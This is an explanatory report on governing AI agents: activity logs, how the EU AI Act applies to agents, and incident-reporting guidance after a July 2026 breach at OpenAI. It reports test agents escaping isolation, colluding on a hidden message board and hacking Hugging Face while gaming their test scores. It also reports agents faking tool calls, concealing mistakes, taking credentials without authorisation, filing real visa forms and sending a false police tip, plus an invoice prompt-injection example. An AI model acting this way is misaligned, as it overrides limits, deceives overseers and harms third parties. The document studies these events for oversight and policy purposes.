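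Written reasoning can also mislead. Khan and colleagues call one form of this "false legibility". In their example, a medical agent misleads both the doctor and the patient by giving an overly simple reason for rejecting a treatment. The joint guidance warns that some AI systems have concealed their intentions or misrepresented their actions. The record of actions may also be unreliable if the agent produces it. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review of the July 2026 agent breach at OpenAI found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

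The best reply is to treat an agent's reasoning as a claim and check it against logs the agent cannot write to. The invoice agent's reasoning would still be useful, because if it mentioned the finance director's confirmation, an investigator would know to look for a planted sentence.

### Objections to keeping records

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping activity logs. Agents may read personal files, and European data protection law can treat logs of that activity as personal data. Business customers also have secrets to protect, and by 2024 some developers were offering them services that kept no logs, though Chan and colleagues note that one such service, from Google, kept them for 72 hours. Logs kept for that long would be little help to the manufacturer if it learned of the fraud a month later, when the real supplier complained that nobody had paid.

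Limits on access reduce this problem but do not remove it, because someone still has to hold the detailed records even if a regulator needs only statistics drawn from them. Chan and colleagues suggest that users or their representatives could control the data through a trust, which would at least prevent the deployer or the government from deciding alone how to use it.

Cost is easier to deal with. The joint guidance acknowledges that long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs and recommends storage methods that keep the important parts. Companies could also log payments in full and only summarize routine reading, but the summaries might leave out important details. A summary of only "30 emails processed" would omit the one email that explained the €40,000 payment.

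A detailed log is also worth stealing. The agencies warn that agent systems attract attackers because they gather prompts, company data and access keys in one place, and a complete log would copy much of this. Kainan and Hershman's format partly solves this problem by allowing the log to store a digest of a document, a short code computed from its contents, while the document itself is kept elsewhere. Anyone with the original document could then check that it was the one the agent had read, but a thief who stole only the log would learn little from the digest.

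The remaining objection to keeping activity records is that nobody will read them. The joint guidance concedes that agents can work faster than people can monitor them and that useful signals are hard to find in the logs. It recommends combining automated analysis with human review, and prioritizing cases where a safeguard blocked an action or a person refused one. A set of agent controls from Singapore's GovTech, as reproduced by LatticeFlow AI, also combines logging with regular review. Khan and colleagues propose software that checks each step against approved rules as it happens, which would prevent a hospital agent from opening the records of patients outside the requesting doctor's care.

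Automated checks catch only what someone thought to write a rule for. The false invoice would have passed unless the manufacturer had a rule about new account numbers. The objection is therefore strong against using logs to prevent harm, but weaker against using them as evidence, because an investigator can read a log after the money has gone even if nobody read it before.

### Why outsiders rarely see the records

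Organisations readily adopt activity records because they benefit from keeping them. A company can use its logs to repair faults, detect attacks and defend itself in a dispute, without waiting for anyone else to adopt the same system. Most large companies already log their other software, so logging agents too is a small step. The cyber-security agencies were also writing for people whose job is to protect their own organisations.

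These incentives reverse when a company shares its logs. The manufacturer's log would show that the company let an agent pay a new account without approval, and the unpaid supplier could use that against it. Researchers might learn something valuable from thousands of such logs, but each company would bear the legal risk and the cost of removing private details.

Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act, an authority that gives its reasons can demand a high-risk system's logs from the developer. The authority has to make a separate request each time, so it doesn't receive regular data on how companies use agents. Outside researchers get no right to see the logs.

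Privacy alone cannot explain this, because US regulators already collect identifiable data about large traders, and the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms. In both cases the law specifies which companies must share data and who may receive it. Writing such rules for agents is harder, because a single agent might give both financial and legal advice and so fall under two regulators, neither of which sees all its activity. Chan and colleagues discussed trusts and independent adjudicators for access requests, but did not design either. Officials who wanted to share agents' records would have had to create an institution to do so, whereas companies that wanted better logs could follow existing security advice.

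## How the EU AI Act has been applied to agents

The EU AI Act contains no rules written for AI agents. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, five months before OpenAI released its Operator agent. According to WatersTechnology's *EU AI Act leaves agents in regulatory limbo*, neither the Act nor the Commission's request for technical standards to support it uses the term "agent". Officials, standards bodies and companies therefore have to interpret how the Act's general terms apply to software that acts by itself. Researchers began asking for such interpretations in 2025 and have received a few, mostly in non-binding documents.

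### Two routes to an agent

Staes-Polet (2025) explained in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, that the Act applies to an agent in two ways. An agent is a general-purpose model with scaffolding added, so one chapter covers the model and another can cover the finished system. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* likewise states that the existing definitions of a model and a system "are sufficient to cover AI agents".

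The EU AI Act requires developers to document general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, rights or the EU market. A model's autonomy and access to tools can help to put it in this group. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how developers can comply and lists four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation.

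These duties fall on the developer of the model underlying the manufacturer's invoice agent. A €40,000 payment to a fraudster is far too small to count as a systemic risk, so the model rules give the manufacturer little protection.

The second route depends on what the system is for. An agent is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas. Paying suppliers is not one of these areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

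That answer is less certain if the manufacturer uses a general office agent. In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider (the Act's word for the developer) limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other documents show that people could well use the system for high-risk purposes.

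| The manufacturer's agent | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Built in-house on a leading model, only to pay invoices | Not high-risk |
| A general office agent whose provider consistently excludes high-risk uses | Not high-risk |
| A general office agent whose provider allows any use | High-risk under the draft guidelines, even if the manufacturer only pays invoices with it |
| An invoice agent that the manufacturer also uses to rank job applicants | High-risk, and the manufacturer may become its provider |

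In the last case, the manufacturer would take on the heavier duties of a provider. The original developer would have to help by providing technical documents, details of known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it had "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

A lighter duty applies regardless of the system's risk level. If the invoice agent writes to suppliers, its provider must make sure the suppliers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The real supplier would then know that software had answered its email, but the rule would not have stopped the payment to the fraudster.

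### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, override or reverse its output, and stop it in "a safe state". Oversight must suit the system's risk and level of autonomy.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The only explicit exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In other cases, people must be able to intervene, but the provider can choose how.

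The article would usually not cover the invoice agent, so a better test is a hiring agent like the one that Chan and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose it handles 300 applications and takes five steps with each: it reads the CV, checks a professional register, gives a score, compares the applicant with others and sends a reply. Nobody could follow all 1,500 steps as they happened, so the person in charge would need a summary of what the agent was doing, alerts about unusual results and a way to stop it.

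Reversing the agent's work would be harder. An employer can correct a score, but a rejected applicant may already have accepted another job. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 wrongly assumes that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and stop or undo it. Someone has to specify in advance what triggers an automatic kill switch, which is difficult when an agent faces unfamiliar situations. A rollback is possible only if there is a safe earlier state. They cite *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, one of the founding texts, on the problem with rollbacks. Kolt himself co-wrote another paper, *Visibility into AI Agents*.

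This criticism is strongest for agents that act immediately on the outside world. But a provider can often design an agent so that it can be stopped in a safe state. The hiring agent, for example, could hold all rejections for two days, so that stopping it on the first day would keep any wrong rejections from reaching applicants. Article 14 could reasonably be read as requiring such a delay, in which case it would affect how developers build agents as well as how people oversee them.

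The employer's duties are more limited. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use if serious risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the duty to follow instructions extends to setting up complex oversight. A regulator could take a stricter view, because if the instructions say that a person must check every rejection, an employer who skips the check has not followed them. But the provider writes the instructions, and a company selling an agent that saves time has little reason to require much checking.

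### Sending every step to a reviewer

The simplest way to satisfy Article 14 on paper would be to have a person approve every step. The hiring manager could reject any of the 1,500 steps, but reviewing them at ten seconds each would take more than four hours, and the manager would have good reason to start approving them without reading.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that human reviewers face not only a large volume of actions but also violations that exist only in a sequence of actions. An agent may read a confidential file and later send an email, and each step can look harmless to a reviewer who sees it alone. An attacker could also lead an agent to the approval point through a series of innocent-looking steps.

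Discrimination in hiring raises the same problem. Article 14 is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but a manager who approves 300 decisions one at a time may never notice that the agent rejects women twice as often as men with similar qualifications. The bias would continue even though the records showed that a human had approved every rejection.

Kaptein and colleagues would instead have separate software check each proposed action against everything the agent had done before. It would call in a person only for risky combinations of actions, and show that person the relevant history. For the hiring agent, it could pause the whole batch when rejection rates for men and women diverged. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, similarly want to move oversight to the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents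 and their tools. Under either proposal, someone would still have to decide which patterns matter. Kaptein and colleagues offer a design without experimental results, and two of them are affiliated with the company Kyvvu.

Having a person approve every step an agent takes may not satisfy even the wording of Article 14. The article requires *effective* oversight by people who can remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A regulator could cite Anthropic's test of approval prompts, in which people let most dangerous commands through, as evidence that approving each step is not effective oversight. The high-risk duties have not started to apply, so no authority has had to decide this. A company designing an agent now might still choose step-by-step approval because it is easy to document.

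### What researchers asked for and what they got

The Future Society's June 2025 report, *Ahead of the Curve*, by Oueslati and Staes-Polet, made the fullest early case for applying the Act to agents. It matched measures for governing agents to the Act's articles and divided the work among model providers, system providers and deployers. Staes-Polet used risk identification as an example when he presented the draft. The model provider maps broad routes to harm, the system provider works out specific scenarios, and the deployer's task is closer to filling in a form. He said model providers have a particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources.

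In the false invoice case, the model's developer would identify planted instructions as a danger. The company that built the agent would consider a fraudster changing a bank account. The manufacturer would answer whether the agent could pay accounts not already on file, and might then notice that it could.

The Code of Practice was published five weeks after the report, following nine months of drafting, so the finished report probably had little effect on it. But the Code addresses some of the same issues. It calls for developers to test models with the tools and scaffolding an agent would have. It also lists the ability to evade human oversight, collusion between AI systems, and failures of coordination between them as sources of systemic risk. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* examines how these passages might apply when agents from different companies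 interact.

The Code is closer to the founding texts where it lists, among possible safeguards, ways to make "ecosystems" of agents safer, such as identification, communication protocols and incident monitoring. All three have counterparts in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, published earlier in 2025. Two of that paper's authors, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung, were also vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the Code. Given these overlaps, the paper likely influenced this item, though the Code does not credit the paper for it.

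The Code contains a much weaker version of the proposal for agent identifiers. Developers who sign it promise to manage systemic risk, but they choose the safeguards they consider appropriate. The Code only recommends identifiers, so signatories may leave them out. By mid-2026 it had 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused to sign.

A member of the European Parliament also asked the Commission how it would regulate agents and whether it planned a dedicated strategy, according to MLex's *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, offered initial views, but they did not satisfy the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky. He warned in November 2025 that the definition of an AI system might not cover agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability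 question*).

The Act defines an AI system partly by its outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A bank transfer is not clearly any of these, but the list is open-ended, and an agent has to decide to pay before it can send the order. Few agents therefore seem likely to fall outside the Act for the reason Lagodinsky raised. The Commission has since stated that the Act's definitions cover agents, although only a court can give a binding interpretation.

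*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, May 2026) set out six questions for standards or official guidance to answer. Official texts had partly addressed some of them.

| Question | What official texts offered |
|---|---|
| How can people oversee an autonomous agent? | Article 14's general wording; details left to standards |
| How should an agent manage personal data that it keeps collecting? | Left to standards |
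| What counts as accurate or robust in an open-ended task? | General measures in the standards work, without a pass mark |
| Which agents built by others must a model's developer consider? | The Code requires tests with tools, but leaves "foreseeable" uses unclear |
| What is adequate protection against loss of control? | The Code names the risk but describes few measures specific to agents |
| Who must deal with harm that arises between agents? | The Code recognises the risk without assigning the task clearly |

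The first three questions went to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. Once the Commission formally accepts their standards, a company that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues reported that members of the responsible committee come largely from industry, and expected the standards in the last quarter of 2026. Because the standards were still unfinished, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) used working documents from January of that year to match the drafts to agents. Developers could use such a comparison to prepare, but it would give them no legal protection if the final text changed.

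### The position in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, postponed the duties most relevant to companies that use agents. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), less than five weeks before the main high-risk duties were due to start. Late standards were a major reason for the delay.

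| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people | Providers and deployers | Since February 2025 |
| Document general-purpose models and manage any systemic risk | Model developers | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Mainly system providers | Since 2 August 2026 |
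| Meet high-risk rules in the eight listed areas, including Article 14 | Providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Meet high-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers | From 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

The logging duties follow the same high-risk timetable. The change came so late that in March 2026 Kaptein and colleagues still gave August 2026 as the date when the high-risk rules would take effect. An employer that planned for that date would have prepared its hiring agent sixteen months early. Because of the delay, Article 14 does not yet protect applicants, though the older right to human intervention under data protection law may.

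The European Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties in July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia*), but it has not committed to issuing guidance specifically on agents. It describes its views on agents as "only preliminary" and will consider a strategy "if need be". The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has invited bids for help with evaluating agents' safety and security. That help could improve the office's ability to test agents, but it would not give employers guidance on supervising them.

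The AI Office's enforcement powers over model developers have also raised the question of whether the Act covers models before their release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations during testing. The Commission holds that duties concerning systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher, who describes the Act as product legislation, built around putting something on the market or into service. Legislation of that kind does not clearly cover an unreleased model that breaks into another company's computers.

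The AI Office can demand information and restrict or recall a model, but it has limited means to do so. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Whether general rules are enough

The Commission holds that the Act already covers the risks. In October 2026 Virkkunen called its rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). There is a good argument for keeping the law general. The Commission says that the boundary between agents and other AI is blurred and still changing. A chapter based on the agents of 2023 might have missed those that run for days or start other agents, and companies could have redesigned their products to fall outside its definition of an agent.

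General rules also let regulators focus on what an agent is used for. An agent that issues small refunds for a shop and one that decides who receives welfare payments may run on the same model, but a mistake by the second can leave someone unable to pay the rent. A single set of duties for all agents could burden the shop without adequately protecting people who depend on welfare.

The Act's history weakens this argument. The appliedAI Institute points out that the 2021 proposal did not mention generative AI. European legislators began discussing general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared, and they then added separate rules for them. The definition of an AI system was already broad enough to include chatbots, but lawmakers did not think the existing duties were sufficient.

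Deployers have difficulty knowing how to comply with the Act. Gardhouse and Oueslati conclude that it applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. For example, they note that its list of attacks on high-risk systems does not name prompt injection. The list does include inputs designed to make a model err, which could cover an instruction hidden in a false invoice. Even if a lawyer accepted that reading, an engineer would still not know which defences were enough. According to *AI Identity*, the Act also does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds the authority delegated to it.

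The Commission could address these problems without a new chapter by keeping the statute general and publishing worked examples, such as a hiring agent with delayed rejections or an office agent that can pay only known suppliers. It could revise the examples as agents change, as Singapore did with its framework after four months. The draft guidelines on general-purpose systems are a step in this direction, but they address whether an agent is high-risk, not how to oversee it. An employer that buys a hiring agent today must choose controls for it before knowing what the standards will require in December 2027.

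## Incident reporting and shutdown after the July 2026 agent breach

By 2025 researchers had proposed automatic monitoring of agents, a reliable way to stop them, and a system for reporting incidents. By June 2026 all three had reached official advice or law, but most of the practical advice was written for agents that companies had already put to use. In July, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. US agencies published guidance for that situation three months later.

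### Where the proposals stood in June 2026

OpenAI's 2023 white paper included both automatic monitoring and the ability to halt an agent. Stopping an agent cleanly can be difficult. If a manufacturer halts its invoice agent after it marks an invoice as paid but before it sends the money, the supplier gets nothing, even though the records show the invoice as paid.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* added incident reporting to the proposals in 2025, but the idea is much older. US pilots, for example, have been able to report close calls to a NASA-run system since 1976.

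By June 2026, the six cyber-security agencies had recommended in their guidance that agents be monitored. The EU AI Act included a duty to make it possible to stop an agent, but that duty covered only high-risk systems and had not yet started to apply.

Incident reporting had gone furthest, because two laws already required it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most incidents on the law's list involve actual death, injury or catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.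 Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The voluntary Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets deadlines for the first report. Developers have two days after a disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and fifteen after other serious harm. In June 2026 the Commission could not yet enforce the duty to report.

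The agent papers cannot have caused the European duty, because it was already part of the political agreement of December 2023. SB 53 has a clearer link to research, though not to research on agents in particular. In June 2025, an expert group convened by California's governor recommended a reporting system for harmful AI events. The following month, the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, amended the bill to incorporate the group's recommendations.

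### The breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it used only internally. The models ran as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got past the controls separating them from the internet and broke into the research systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated with a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, which lasted several days. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the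 test was scored. OpenAI similarly describes the break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, and its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found. The outside investigators had only six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

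The breach is a borderline case under SB 53. It caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company and shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exemption for tests might not apply, since OpenAI designed these tests to measure hacking, not whether the models would escape. The European Code's five-day deadline for serious cyber breaches fits better, but whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models is disputed.

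### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate agents. The document uses "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI". CAISI, the NIST centre that worked on it, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

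The definition of an "SI agent" is almost the same as NIST's January definition of an AI agent, so it would include the manufacturer's invoice agent. When the agencies mean more powerful systems, they add words such as "highly capable".

An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the agents' task or ensure human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

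An action is not "uninstructed" if an attacker asked for it. The manufacturer's €40,000 payment is therefore a cyber-security incident but not a control incident, because the agent followed a sentence planted in the fraudster's email. If the agent had instead split a €60,000 bill into smaller payments, without anyone suggesting it, to avoid the limit above which a clerk must approve payments, that would be a control incident. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example.

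*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a real case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The case fits the definition of a control incident even though nobody hacked anything, but it would probably not have to be reported under SB 53 or the EU rules.

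The July breach is harder to classify because some agents may have acted on messages from other agents. If an agent can be an "adversarial source", the agents that followed its messages were acting on instructions. The words "one or more" agents allow a simpler reading, in which the whole group's behaviour is a single incident.

The agencies also define a "control near-miss", an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. OpenAI's technical report describes two earlier events that were at least near-misses. In May, agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

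The outage may already have been a control incident, depending on what counts as "significant". The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave further work on scoring for later. Two developers could therefore classify the same event differently, and one with a high threshold could treat agents escaping their intended channels as a minor fault.

### The ten practices

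The practices adapt NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which companies already use to organise their security work. "Prepare" combines three of the framework's six functions, while "detect", "respond" and "recover" keep their names. Reporting comes under "respond" in the framework but has its own stage here. The table's last column applies each stage to OpenAI's tests.

| Stage | Practices | What it could have meant before or after the July breach |
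|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond | Restrict agents to intended channels and rehearse an escape |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors | Notice in May that isolated agents were communicating |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Save the agents' messages and stop the tests |
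| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Check that agents could not set up another message board |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | Tell Hugging Face, the agencies and the public |

The agencies advise developers to send any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, and to look for hidden ways agents could communicate. They also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI monitors during tests, because there was too much data for researchers to sift through. A developer could still follow the agencies' advice by adding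 fixed technical limits and having people examine cases where an agent hits one.

OpenAI concluded in its own report that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company had proposed automatic monitoring in 2023 and built monitoring into its products, but these tests did not have the same protection. Tests may need monitoring more than products do, because developers switch off other safeguards to find out what a model can do. OpenAI has since promised to monitor its models' written reasoning more widely and to centralise its incident response.

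For shutdown, the agencies recommend a policy that sets out a response to each kind of event, and software that enforces it automatically. They also say developers should be able to block, contain or terminate agents quickly. This goes beyond the white paper's proposal, which focused mainly on a user's ability to halt an agent. When hundreds of agents run for days, a person may not notice a problem in time to stop them.

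Restarting agents is a separate decision. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to be more involved in pausing and resuming projects, and to learn about the risks first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a reason for caution. A wipe removed the agents' message board, but the agents could still recreate it, and it was back before the attack on Hugging Face.

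Hoefer says that after an incident, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and write an after-action report. They should also keep tamper-resistant logs. Such logs would have been useful in July, since some of the agents' transcripts contained faked tool calls.

Developers can report both incidents and near-misses to NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The practices therefore cover many events that SB 53 and the EU rules do not, but reporting is voluntary. A week earlier, however, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. On 15 October it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a way to do so.

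Some companies already followed the last practice, public disclosure. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July and kept updating a web page about harm to third parties. It published its technical report on 26 August, the same day METR published its findings. In September it disclosed six cases of unexpected model behaviour, including concealing mistakes and acquiring credentials without authorisation, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026).

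Such openness carries a legal risk. Hoefer notes that a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor exactly what a company knew and when. In November, California sued OpenAI over the breach, which may make other developers more careful about what they write down. US aviation regulators address this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has proposed that AI reporting rules cover near-misses and encourage early, candid reports. Voluntary guidance cannot give developers legal immunity, so that part of the proposal would probably need legislation.

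### Whether the breach caused the guidance

The October guidance came almost three years after OpenAI published its white paper and 87 days after the breach became public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reported the breach on 21 July. The timing alone does not show that the breach had more effect than years of research.

NIST had started work well before July 2026, however. Under the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, it was to help bring AI into standards for incident response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 people on 14 May 2026 that resulted from this plan. One presentation, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished continuous sharing of safety information from a formal report to a government body. NIST's list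 of speakers (2026) includes a manager from Amazon Web Services, who argued that companies had to rethink each phase of incident response when the asset under attack was a model or an autonomous agent.

Slides that two NIST officials presented that day are the clearest evidence of continuity. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, separated attacks on AI from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. AI was the "object" of an attack and the "subject" of a malfunction. The October guidance makes nearly the same distinction, calling an SI system the *source* of a control incident and a computer system the *target* of a cyber-security incident. Two months before the breach, Raunak and Cihon had also planned recommendations for responding to malfunctions.

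Their plan differed from the eventual guidance. It grouped misuse with malfunction and counted only events that caused harm, while the October definition excludes actions directed by an attacker and does not require harm. According to Hale (2026) in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, the guidance also concentrates on training and evaluation, especially of unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's July tests closely fit that description. The malfunctions on the May slides included hallucinations, sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended). OpenAI later linked reward hacking to the breach, but the slides did not mention agents escaping from a test.

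The breach therefore probably hastened work already under way and changed its focus, as did similar escapes that Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that summer. The White House's demand in October may have affected the publication date, but three agencies are unlikely to have written all ten practices in the following week. Much of NIST's broader plan remains unfinished. Its report on the workshop, published in November, lists as future work an update to its general incident-response guidelines and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

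The agencies could also act quickly because their guidance is voluntary. In 2022 Congress passed a law to make operators of critical infrastructure report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. The rule to implement it missed its statutory deadline and was then delayed further, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still waiting for White House review in November 2026. A binding rule for AI agents could also take years, even after a widely known breach.

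There is less evidence that the founding papers on agents influenced the practices. The agencies say that the practices build on existing cyber-security work. In the preparation stage, they cite a control in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for the ability to stop an agent, and NIST's incident-response guide for channels that receive outside reports. The stage's other references support familiar measures such as least privilege, supply-chain security and recovery drills, which the agencies could have recommended without any paper on agents.

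Some of the wording resembles that of a different line of research, AI control, which looks for safeguards that work even if a model tries to get around them. Redwood Research helped establish the field in 2023. The agencies advise developers to have people and AI systems try to defeat their "SI control measures", and to watch for agents that copy a model or run it without monitoring. Both concerns are prominent in AI control research. Ryan Greenblatt, a lead author of Redwood's early work, also helped METR investigate the July breach. It is therefore plausible that AI control research influenced the advice, but "control" is an ordinary word in computer security, and security teams have long tested their defences by attacking them.

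Peter Cihon may also have brought ideas from agent research into NIST. He had co-written a 2025 paper on measuring agents' autonomy before he presented the May plan. The October guidance lists only agencies as its authors, so his role in it is unclear.

### Voluntary practices and affected outsiders

The practices are at the "recommended" level. The NSA and its partners "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt them, but a developer can ignore them without penalty (NSA, 2026). Had the practices existed in May 2026, OpenAI could still have chosen not to disclose its agents' unexpected communication.

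Critics of voluntary oversight had raised this problem before the guidance came out. In September Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the AI testing company AiEnsured, told Business Standard that advanced AI needed an independent regulator with the power to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay releases. His company could benefit from more mandatory testing, but his argument also applies to the October practices, because a developer that misses a warning also decides whether to report it.

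Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, told the newspaper that India should keep rules voluntary for models and make them binding where companies use AI in areas such as hiring or credit. This approach might suit a country that mostly uses foreign models, but it would not have prevented the July breach, which happened before any customer used the research model.

The agencies advise developers to work with independent auditors and evaluators, but the developer still chooses whether to invite an auditor and which one. Johnson reports that critics already think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few small research organisations, including METR and Redwood Research.

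Another criticism came in December, when Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which helps businesses respond to cyber-attacks, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

This criticism goes too far if it means the agencies forgot about outsiders. The preparation stage includes channels for affected third parties to report incidents and send information to the developer. The ten practices also include coordinating with affected parties, which is listed before notifying the government. A company in Hugging Face's position would have a channel for sending its evidence and could expect a cooperative developer to contact it.

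The criticism is stronger as an objection to the guidance's intended audience. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and perhaps those that deploy them. It gives a company affected by an incident no right to prompt notice, the agents' records or compensation. If the developer decides that the incident was not significant, the affected company may never hear about it.

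Delays can also leave outsiders uninformed. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and the department learned of it in early October. Police criticised the delay. If a rule had required notice within 24 hours of detection, the police would have learned of it days earlier at most, because Anthropic took about two months to detect it. An inbound reporting channel might not have helped either, because the police would first have had to know that the tip came from an AI agent and whose agent it was.

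## Public agent identifiers, registries and rollback tools

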